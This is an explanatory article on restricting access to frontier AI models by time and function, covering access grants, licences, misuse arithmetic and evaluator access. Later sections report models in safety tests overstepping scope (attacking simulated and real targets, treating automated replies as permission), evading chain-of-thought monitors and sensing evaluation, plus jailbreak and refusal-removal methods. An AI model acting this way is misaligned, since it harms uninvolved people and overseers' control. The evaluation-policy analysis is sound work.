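# Time-limited and feature-restricted access to frontier AI models

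## What it means to limit access by time and by function

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. Developers often do not give everyone access to these models at once. They may let an outside testing organisation examine a model for a few weeks before release, or reserve a released model's more dangerous functions for security teams whose identity they have checked. In both cases, the developer sets an end date for access and withholds some of the model's capabilities.

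### Hosted models and downloaded weights

Whether a developer can keep such limits in force depends mostly on where the model runs. A trained model consists largely of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, the model is hosted. Users send text in and get text back, and the developer can add a filter, remove a function or close an account at any time. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can copy them, run them and train them further, and nothing the developer does afterwards affects those copies. When OpenAI published two such models in August 2025, it acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could retrain them to get past their refusals, and that the company would have no way to add protections or withdraw access.

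In June 2026, the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the same day Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling both models for every customer. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the shutdown covered everyone because Anthropic had said it could not block only foreign persons at short notice. A developer can therefore switch off a hosted model within hours, but it can exclude a particular group only if it already knows which users belong to that group.

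Hosting helps limit access only as long as the weights stay on the server. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights later. Someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### What lies between the user and the model

Many of the functions that a developer can grant or withhold apply at different stages of a request. A person can type prompts into a chat window, while a program sends them through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that lets one piece of software use another. API access matters to testers because a program can send thousands of prompts unattended. A rate limit caps how many requests an account may make in a given time. A safety classifier, a separate model that screens prompts or outputs, blocks those it scores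 as harmful. Many current models write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the answer, and the developer can show the user all of it, a summary, or nothing.

These layers make it necessary to distinguish a model from a system. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use "model" for the trained network and "system" for the network combined with an interface, data connections and safety filters. One model can underlie many systems with quite different risks. If a system refuses an evaluator's dangerous request, the refusal shows that the system held on that occasion, but it is little evidence of what the model could do for someone who had bypassed the filter.

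An evaluator needs to know which version of the model they are testing. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model before its release, typically uses these checkpoints, so the tested version can differ from the one customers later receive. A developer may also keep a helpful-only model, a version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Evaluators can use it to measure dangerous abilities directly, but the lack of refusals also makes it hazardous to share. An evaluator's level of access is usually classed as black-box (outputs only), grey-box (some internals as well) or white-box (all relevant internals, with the ability to change them).

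### The four terms of an access grant

An access grant gives permission to use a model and specifies who may use it, which functions they may use, for what purpose and until when. The two grants below are invented.

| Term | A testing firm | A hospital's security team |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Four named employees | Six named employees, through their hospital accounts |
| Which functions | API access to one unreleased checkpoint and its helpful-only version; full chain of thought; at most 10,000 requests a day; no further training of the model | The released model, with its cybersecurity classifier adjusted to permit searches for software flaws; all other classifiers unchanged; chain of thought in summary |
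| What purpose | To measure whether the model can carry out cyberattacks, and to report the results to the developer | To find and repair flaws in the hospital's own systems |
| Until when | 2 to 16 March, both days included | Six months, renewable after a review |

The testing firm gets the more dangerous version for the shorter time. Its access window, the period from the first to the last day it can use the model, is 15 days, so the daily cap limits it to 150,000 requests in total. If the firm spends the first five days setting up accounts and repairing test software, it loses a third of those requests. How much testing the firm can do depends on both the time limit and the limits on function.

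Purpose is the hardest of the four terms to enforce, because a server can check a login, a list of permitted functions and a date but cannot determine why someone is asking. A request to find the flaw in a piece of code looks much the same whether the code belongs to the hospital or to a company that the user means to rob. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) distinguishes controls built into the software from procedural ones, such as vetting applicants, setting rules of use and watching for breaches. Purpose limits rely mainly on procedural controls, and therefore on how carefully people check applicants and read the logs.

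### Three meanings of "licence"

Writers on this subject use the word "licence" for three different permissions, which come from different parties and fail in different ways.

A contractual licence is permission from the developer. Such licences are common and can be very loose. OpenAI distributes the open-weight models mentioned above under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that broadly allows use, modification and redistribution, including for commercial purposes, subject to the company's usage policy. OpenAI does not serve these models through its own API, so its rate limits do not apply to them. If a licence is stricter and the user holds a copy of the weights, the developer can take legal action over a breach but cannot shut off access.

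An export licence is permission from a government. The order to Anthropic required one, which was new. Mayer Brown points out that the US Commerce Department had consistently held that using cloud software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The department later withdrew the requirement, as Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

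A technical licence is a signed token that software or hardware checks before it will run. The most detailed proposals concern the chips that run AI models rather than the models themselves. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a design in which a regulator issues a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a fixed number of clock cycles, the ticks by which a processor works. The chip checks that the file contains the chip's identity number, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a sensible figure, and that the signature matches the regulator's key. It then counts down the cycles as it works, and at zero it halts until it receives another file. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, or about a week of continuous use at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The cycle count therefore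 serves as a rough time limit, and an owner who switches the chip off loses whatever is left of the current file's allowance.

Technical licences for AI chips are mostly still proposals. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cites one related commercial product, Intel On Demand, through which customers pay to unlock functions of a processor, and describes research on AI versions as nascent. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or treaty body issue licences and refuse renewals to halt AI development on hardware already in use. Nobody has yet shown that such a scheme would withstand tampering by owners who possess the chips and have a strong motive. Shevlane considers a simpler arrangement, a software key that expires, for a copy of a model on a user's own machine, and judges it less secure than hosting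 the model. The developer also cannot see what the user does with the copy.

### From staged release to structured access

The practice of releasing a language model in steps goes back to GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. The model wrote coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. Of the four sizes it had built, OpenAI released the smallest, with 124 million parameters, immediately. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI planned to study each size in use before deciding on the next.

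During those nine months OpenAI monitored public forums for signs of misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported some discussion of misusing GPT-2 but almost no sign that anyone was building the tools to do so, though it conceded that states and skilled criminal groups would be hard to observe. This is weak evidence that the delay prevented harm, because OpenAI would have seen the same thing if few people had wanted to misuse the model in the first place. OpenAI also did not fully control the delay, since students at Brown University independently built and published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done.

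OpenAI lent its larger models to research partners, among them Cornell University and a centre for the study of terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, under a less well-known agreement that Solaiman and colleagues summarised. The agreement has all four terms of an access grant. Only the partner could use the model, it could not pass the model on, it could use it only for purposes listed in an annex specific to that partner, and the agreement ended automatically with the evaluation period. Partners had to report every four weeks and submit any manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse publication only on grounds of safety. Some partners received the model itself, others a secure interface for generating text from it, and some may have had both. A partner with its own copy lost the right to use the model on the end date, but the copy remained until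 someone deleted it.

Shevlane built his argument on this weakness. He saw GPT-2 as a case of selective disclosure, in which OpenAI chose which files to hand out and when, but had no control over them afterwards. Limiting the model's size was also an imprecise control, because a smaller model is worse at nearly everything, including harmless tasks. He saw a more general problem with sharing a dual-use technology as information. Users learn either too little to use it at all or enough to use it for anything, they can pass on what they have, and the giver cannot take it back.

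His alternative, structured access, lets people use a model without giving them its files. It combines limits on how the model is used with controls that stop users from modifying or reproducing it to get around those limits. An early example was GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, which OpenAI hosted and opened to approved users. OpenAI permitted some uses, such as extracting keywords, prohibited others, such as spam, and judged doubtful ones, such as writing social media posts, case by case. Shevlane responded to the objection that structured access concentrates power in the developer by saying that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. His scheme does not require this, however, and without it the rules are set by a company that also sells the product.

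Structured access had a second purpose from the start, which was to let outsiders study models they could not download. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) examined 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what those outsiders would need. Of the 37 papers from private firms, 26 relied wholly on models to which the researchers had internal access. Only one of the 18 academic papers did; ten of the others used openly available models and five used an API. Seven interviewees, all based mainly at universities, said that lack of access determined which projects they took on. The sample of papers is small, dates from early 2023 and leans towards industry, since the search began with the publications of five AI companies and research groups. It also leaves out studies that were never carried out for lack of access,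 and the interviews are most useful for filling that gap. Bucknall and Trager also found that sending prompts and reading the answers was enough for many evaluations at the time, though researchers doubted that it would remain so.

### The conflict between security and testing

An evaluator testing for dangerous abilities has to do much of what an attacker would do. To learn whether a model can write working attack code, the evaluator must ask for some, and an effective safety classifier will block the request. Shevlane recommends a quota on requests to defend against model stealing, in which someone trains a copy on the original's outputs, but an evaluator also needs many outputs to tell a real effect from chance. An early expiry date shortens the time for which a stolen password is useful, but it also leaves less time for elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can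 do through prompting, tools or further training. When elicitation falls short, the test is likely to miss a dangerous capability that the model has (a false negative), and the developer releases the model with more confidence than the evidence supports.

Removing the limits for evaluators creates security risks. Each increase in access gives a thief more to steal, and an evaluator's account may keep working after the access window has closed, a fault known as access persistence. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts from AI companies, testing organisations and elsewhere in a project supported by Google. They describe a stalemate in which developers restrict access because of security concerns and evaluators go without the information they need. They found no accepted framework that matches each kind of test to the access it requires and the security risks that follow, so developers and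 evaluators decide on access separately in each agreement, usually before anyone knows what the model can do.

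## How much misuse such limits can prevent

Filters, end dates and identity checks guard against different harms, so a developer needs to know which harm it wants to prevent before choosing a limit. Hurel and colleagues list seven categories of security risk that can arise from giving an outside evaluator access. They treat an eighth, weaponisation, as an outcome of the other seven.

### Which limits act on which risks

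In model theft, an adversary obtains a working copy of the model, either by taking the weights or by training a copy on the model's outputs (distillation). In capability reconstruction, the adversary steals enough knowledge of the training methods and data to build a similar model. In model manipulation, the adversary alters the model, for example by planting a backdoor or removing its safety training, and every later user receives the altered version.

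In a safety bypass, the attacker gets round the model's refusals without changing the model, either with a carefully written prompt (a jailbreak) or by hiding instructions in an email or document that the model will read (prompt injection). Accidental exposure is a mistake that reveals sensitive material, with no attacker involved. Credential compromise means that someone else has obtained an evaluator's login. Both this and access persistence, where a login still works after its end date, can make the other risks worse. Weaponisation is the use of the model's abilities to do real harm, such as breaking into computer networks.

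Withholding functions is the surest defence against theft and manipulation, because evaluators cannot copy weights they cannot read or plant a backdoor in weights they cannot change. Rate limits slow distillation. Safety classifiers make it harder to bypass the model's safeguards or weaponise it, and identity checks reduce the number of people who can try. An end date helps mainly against stolen or forgotten logins. It does little about accidental exposure, which can happen on the first day.

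In the RUSI matrix, Hurel and colleagues rate how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means the access is a primary mechanism, without which the attack would be significantly harder. "Medium" means it helps meaningfully, and "low" means its contribution is indirect or limited. A dash means the combination is not applicable.

| Access to | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Model manipulation | Safety bypass | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
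|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Model internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
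| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools and software | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Permission to change the model's internals has four high ratings, more than any other row. But even plain querying is rated high for safety bypass and medium for theft, since a model can be distilled from its answers alone. A developer that limits evaluators to black-box access therefore reduces the risk of theft but does not eliminate it.

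These ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues based on published research, reported incidents and their consultations, and they call them indicative rather than conclusive. Their sponsor, Google, develops frontier models. Most of the incidents that illustrate the categories did not involve evaluators. The closest is from February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers without adequate protection and the weights appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The example for access persistence is a folder that an Anthropic contractor left open to the public, which is a configuration error rather than an account that stayed active past its end date.

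Some of the dashes in the matrix, which mark missing ratings, are also hard to accept. The matrix has no rating for access persistence where an evaluator can read the weights, yet a forgotten account with that access would be among the worst to leave open. Hurel and colleagues themselves write that persistence amplifies threats across every type of access.

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) think it unlikely that evaluators would leak proprietary information. They mention an extreme case in which a malicious evaluator uses a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack, but they think safeguards already common in other industries can probably contain such risks. They do not estimate how often these harms occur or how much damage they cause.

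### A worked illustration

A rough calculation shows how limits on users, functions and time combine:

expected harmful successes = accounts × malicious share × attempts per week × success rate × weeks

The malicious share is the fraction of account holders who intend harm. Attempts are counted per malicious account, and the success rate is the fraction of attempts that give the attacker what they wanted. All the numbers below are invented for illustration.

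A hypothetical public tier has 1,000,000 accounts, of which one in 10,000 is malicious. Each of those 100 users makes ten attempts at misuse a week, and the safety classifiers stop 99% of these attempts. That leaves 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 10 × 0.01 = 10 successful attempts a week.

A vetted tier has 500 accounts, with the filters off so that security teams can work. The malicious share is higher, at 0.002, because a tier without filters attracts people who will lie to get in. That makes one malicious user on average, who also tries ten times a week but succeeds half the time, for an average of 5 successful attempts a week (500 × 0.002 × 10 × 0.5).

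| Arrangement | In 1 week | In 4 weeks | In 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tier, filters on | 10 | 40 | 520 |
| Public tier, filters off | 500 | 2,000 | 26,000 |
| Vetted tier, filters off | 5 | 20 | 260 |
| Vetted tier, filters off, malicious account removed after one week | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An account in the vetted tier is a thousand times as dangerous as a public one, but the vetted tier as a whole produces half as many harmful successes as the public tier because it has so few accounts. Restricting the unfiltered model prevents 495 harmful successes a week, the difference between the second and third rows.

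Shortening the vetted tier's grant from 52 weeks to 4 cuts the expected total from 260 to 20. If monitoring finds and removes the malicious account after one week, however, the total is 5 with either grant length, because an end date reduces misuse by a known set of users only if it comes before detection.

Monitoring that reliable is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that monitoring has an even chance of catching the account after a week and otherwise never catches it. The expected total over 52 weeks is then 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 260 = 132.5, compared with 12.5 over 4 weeks, so an earlier end date again lowers the expected total.

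Thieves can also take over honest users' accounts. If they steal one account in a thousand each week, they gain half an account a week on average. Even if the developer shuts each stolen account after a week, the thieves add 2.5 successes a week, or 10 over four weeks and 130 over a year.

Because the formula multiplies its factors, a tenfold error in any one of them produces a tenfold error in the answer. A developer can count accounts and weeks exactly, and it can estimate the success rate by attacking its own filters. Its figure for the malicious share is close to a guess, because impostors who pass the vetting do not show up in its data. In a small tier, chance also affects the result. With 500 independent users and a malicious share of 0.002, there is a 37% probability that nobody is malicious and a 26% probability that two or more people are, so the year could pass without harm or with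 520 successes.

The formula also counts every success equally, although an intrusion into a hospital's network does far more damage than a convincing spam email. And it includes successes that malicious users could have achieved without the model. If they can download an unrestricted model of similar ability, most of the vetted tier's five weekly successes would happen anyway, so restricting access would prevent little misuse.

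### Harm that outlasts the grant

When a user's access ends, they can no longer prompt the model. They keep whatever they have already obtained from it, and closing the account does not undo any harm that results.

Such limits most clearly fail to prevent misuse once someone has a copy of the model's weights. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes publicly releasing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities as a persistent and irreversible misuse risk. Anyone with the weights can also get past the model's refusals, as OpenAI acknowledged of its own open-weight models.

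Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic researchers weakened the refusals of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, while leaving it able to perform most of its normal tasks. They used abliteration, a technique that edits the model's weights. A thief could do the same to a stolen copy of a closed model. In the calculation, the number of weeks would then have no limit, and only the thief's hardware would limit the attempts per week.

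Users also keep the outputs they have collected after their access ends. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models through large-scale automated querying. Hurel and colleagues point out that OpenAI alleged abuse of its API, not a break-in. If DeepSeek did this, closing the accounts would have stopped further collection but would not have affected the answers already collected or any model trained on them.

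An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, and it runs without the model that wrote it. The malicious user in the illustration loses access after a week but keeps whatever he made in that time. If his five successes were exploits, the count of five would understate the damage, because he could use each one against many victims until they fixed the flaw.

An end date therefore does little to prevent harms of this kind, because a single day of access may be enough to cause them. A developer worried that its weights will be stolen gains more by keeping them inaccessible throughout the access window than by shortening the window.

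### The head start for defenders

Restricting access may be useful even if it only delays misuse. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of software flaws, to 40 large technology organisations through Project Glasswing. Anthropic said the strict limits would give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers could exploit them, according to an AFP report in The Standard. A week later, OpenAI restricted access to its GPT-5.4-Cyber model, but it objected to deciding centrally who may defend themselves and wanted to give access to as many legitimate defenders as possible.

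OpenAI's objection matters because a head start helps only the people who receive it and the users of their software. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a case outside any such programme. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, the head of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated because hospitals can't adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week.

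A head start for defenders works against a particular flaw only if they find it, write a fix and get the fix onto users' machines before attackers have a comparable model.

Finding and repairing flaws can be quick. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after gaining access to Mythos Preview, roughly as many as in the previous 14 months combined. These figures come from a single organisation, and many of the bugs may never have been useful to an attacker.

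*The Epoch Brief* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a spike in disclosed vulnerabilities after the Mythos model arrived. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki of Epoch AI's June newsletter, spending on the search for flaws rose at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the model.

Installing the repairs takes longer, and publishing one shows attackers where the flaw was. They can compare the old code with the new, try to work out the flaw, and then attack people who have not yet updated. This used to require expertise that few people had. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview, working alone, built exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox security patches. It also produced 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, without the source code, that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

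Open-weight models can now do some of this too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a result from 29 October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 built working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. Anthropic gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw. According to Kumari, the model combined them into an exploit in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention.

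A restricted programme that finds flaws faster also produces more published repairs for attackers to study. In *a year to fix security*, the blogger jyn concludes that frontier models can find and fix the flaws in the time available, and that deploying the fixes is the hard part.

### How soon open-weight models catch up

The head start lasts at most until attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere, and a rival developer may supply one almost at once. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month, and AISI says both were responsible for some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever measured. Rivals with closed models can restrict access too, but an open-weight model of similar ability ends the head start for everyone.

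In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lag in general ability had averaged four months since January. This was 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, an aggregate score of model capability, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had estimated a lag of around three months.

Skill at cyberattacks is more relevant here, and AISI measured it separately in July. It found that the leading open-weight models performed like frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks that each tested a particular skill, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. The longer tests used simulated networks. One required a 32-step attack on about 20 machines, which AISI estimated would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.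 GLM-5.2 got only as far on these longer tests as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

AISI treats the network tests as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them, and the networks lacked active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The US government's testing body, CAISI, likewise judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities to be similar to those of Opus 4.6.

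In the most recent estimate, from 16 October 2026, Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on its index of cyber capability. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so this does not show that the gap has widened since July.

Anthropic's own comparison suggests a shorter lag in one important skill, building exploits. On ExploitBench, a set of flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, Kumari reports. The difference could easily be chance. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 25 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The lag on this benchmark was that short even though the summary on jc-aiwiki puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in this skill.

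However, Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning against open models, and Z.ai's own figures show its model still well behind the newest closed ones. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Anthropic's later Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. These percentages evidently use a different scoring method from Anthropic's count of complete exploits.

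All of these estimates depend on benchmarks, which can make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. A post on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. This is less of a concern for AISI, which uses its own tests.

Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that the security firm Irregular reviewed in its flaw-finding tests of GLM-5.3. A model that remembers the original code can spot a flaw the testers have inserted without being equally good at finding new ones. Closed models also do this, so it is unclear how it affects the gap between them and open-weight models. In Irregular's separate tests of multistage attacks, GLM-5.3 refused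 nothing and completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an open-weight model.

Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that people on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2 for hacking (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

Z.ai also gave defenders a head start with GLM-5.3. It first let only selected security partners use the model, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported, and planned to hold back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary hold with the standing restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Mozilla needed all of April to make its 423 repairs with Mythos Preview,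 and a repair does not protect users until they install it, so two weeks is enough for only the most urgent fixes.

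## Choosing which functions evaluators receive

A test can miss a dangerous capability for several reasons, and each function a developer grants evaluators rules out some of those reasons. The table below lists the functions from shallowest to deepest. It draws on Charnock and colleagues and on *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025), which lists the tests that each depth of access allows.

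Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. Gradients measure how much the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

| Function | Test it makes possible | False negative it helps prevent | What it exposes |
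|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries before release | Dangerous questions, benchmarks, attempted jailbreaks | A capability that no outsider looked for in time | Answers on which a thief could train a copy |
| Raw chain of thought | Reading why the model failed or refused | A refusal or deliberate underperformance that looks like inability | Reasoning text, which is also useful for training a copy |
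| Helpful-only model | Measuring ability when the model does not refuse | A capability hidden behind trained refusals | A model that will help anyone who has the login |
| Classifiers off | Running an attack task to its end | A filter that stops the run too early | Harmful outputs, and outside systems if the model is online |
| Log-probabilities | Measuring the chance of a rare, short answer | An answer too rare to turn up in a sample | Clues to the model's size and architecture |
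| Fine-tuning | Training the model on a task it appears unable to do | A capability that prompts fail to reach | Datasets and methods for removing safeguards |
| Activations and gradients | Searching for backdoors or internal signs of deception; altering internal states | Hidden behaviour that no tested input triggers | Material for reconstructing parts of the model |

Charnock and colleagues classify everything up to and including switching off the classifiers as black-box access, because the evaluator still sees only text. An evaluator with black-box access may therefore have a far more dangerous version of the model than the public does.

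### Getting past refusals and filters

A helpful-only model may still have safety classifiers running alongside it, so evaluators who want to measure a model's full capabilities often need both the helpful-only version and the classifiers switched off. They can also run the same tests with and without the safeguards to see how much protection the safeguards add. In a hypothetical test, if a model completed 30 of 100 attack tasks with its classifier off and 3 with it on, the classifier would have prevented 90% of the successes.

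Evaluators who receive neither function can try to jailbreak the model. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that finds jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems. But jailbreaking uses up part of the access window, and an evaluator who fails at it cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability being tested or a better jailbreak would have revealed it.

AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, reported on 28 September 2026, shows what evaluators can see with the classifiers off. Before OpenAI released the model, AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, gave the model a security-testing task in a simulated environment and watched whether it attacked software outside the scope of the task. The model completed a supply chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others will install, in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6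 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, though Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that AISI ran a smaller set of tests on GPT-5.5.

AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Evaluators who saw only the model's actions would have missed this reasoning.

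These percentages measure how often the model attacked in AISI's scenarios. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. AISI also ran the test without OpenAI's classifiers, so the results don't measure how well those classifiers work.

However, a simulation protects outsiders, whom an earlier test put at risk. In July 2026, AISI was testing models with their classifiers off and with access to the open internet, to match what a capable human attacker could use. On 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 attempts by seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The discussion of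 evaluator access has mostly concerned theft from the AI developer, but the people at risk here were software developers who had no part in the test.

Raw chain of thought exposes less, and it helps an evaluator tell whether a model is refusing a task or can't do it. A plan to deceive is still important evidence of a model's intentions, but an innocent chain of thought is less reassuring than it was. OpenAI found that models of the Astra class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed them to do so. It saw no evidence that they were hiding reasoning inside ordinary text. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, evades this monitoring better in some tests and shows more signs of knowing when it is being evaluated.

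### How many samples a rare answer takes

Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer many times and then a dangerous one. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt once in 1,000 tries. The chance that *n* independent tries all miss it is 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the evaluator needs this to fall to 0.05:

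*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994

An evaluator needs about 298 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, an answthat appears once in 100 tries, and about 29,956 for one that appears once in 10,000. A good rule of thumb is to divide three by the rate. The testing firm in the invented access grant at the start had 150,000 requests in total, enough to check only about 50 prompts for answers as rare as one in 1,000.

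With 2,994 tries, the evaluator expects to see three dangerous answers but could easily see one or five. That is enough tries to detect the behaviour but too few to measure how common it is. Measuring the rate to within 20% takes about 96,000 tries. If 2,994 tries produce no dangerous answers, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in 1,000 for that prompt and those settings. The rate may differ for other prompts. OpenAI similarly warns, in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that an absence of observed failures in its own alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

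Log-probabilities can greatly reduce the number of requests an evaluator needs to measure how often a model gives a dangerous answer. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the ones before it. Suppose a dangerous answer has five tokens with probabilities of 0.05, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5. Their product is 0.001. If the developer's API can score an answer that the evaluator supplies, the evaluator can get this figure from one request instead of thousands. The API must apply the sampling settings that customers will have, because these can make unlikely tokens rarer or exclude them.

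This works well when the evaluator can write the dangerous answer down in advance, as with a multiple-choice question or a particular command. If the same instructions could be worded in a million ways, the evaluator can score some of the wordings and add up the results, but the total is only a lower limit. Models that reason before answering are harder to evaluate because the probability of the answer depends on the reasoning, so the evaluator has to sample many chains of thought and average the results.

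Log-probabilities help little with long agentic tasks, in which a model uses software tools over many steps. A recent example is AISI's Zero Energy range, a simulated company network with strong defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards disabled, took control of the range's research systems in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. An agent can reach its goal by many routes, so any one transcript has a probability close to zero, even for a model that always succeeds. The agent's next step also depends on how the network responds, which the model's log-probabilities do not cover.

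The evaluator has to repeat the whole task instead. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so 2,994 runs would cost about $503,000 and take about 46,000 hours, or 19 days with 100 copies working at once. Log-probabilities are still useful at a single step. An evaluator can pause a run just before a decision and read the probability that the next command is an attack, but that probability applies only to that point in that run.

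### Changing the model to find hidden abilities

Evaluators who rely on prompts can miss an ability however many samples they take, because they may never think of the prompt that reveals it. Casper and colleagues argued this in 2024 in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. In Hurel and colleagues' summary, evaluators can try only a limited number of inputs, their choice of inputs is biased, and they may misjudge why a model produced an output if they do not know how it was designed. At the time, black-box access usually meant querying a model with its safeguards in place. AISI has since obtained models without their classifiers, so the open question now is what evaluators gain by also altering the model itself.

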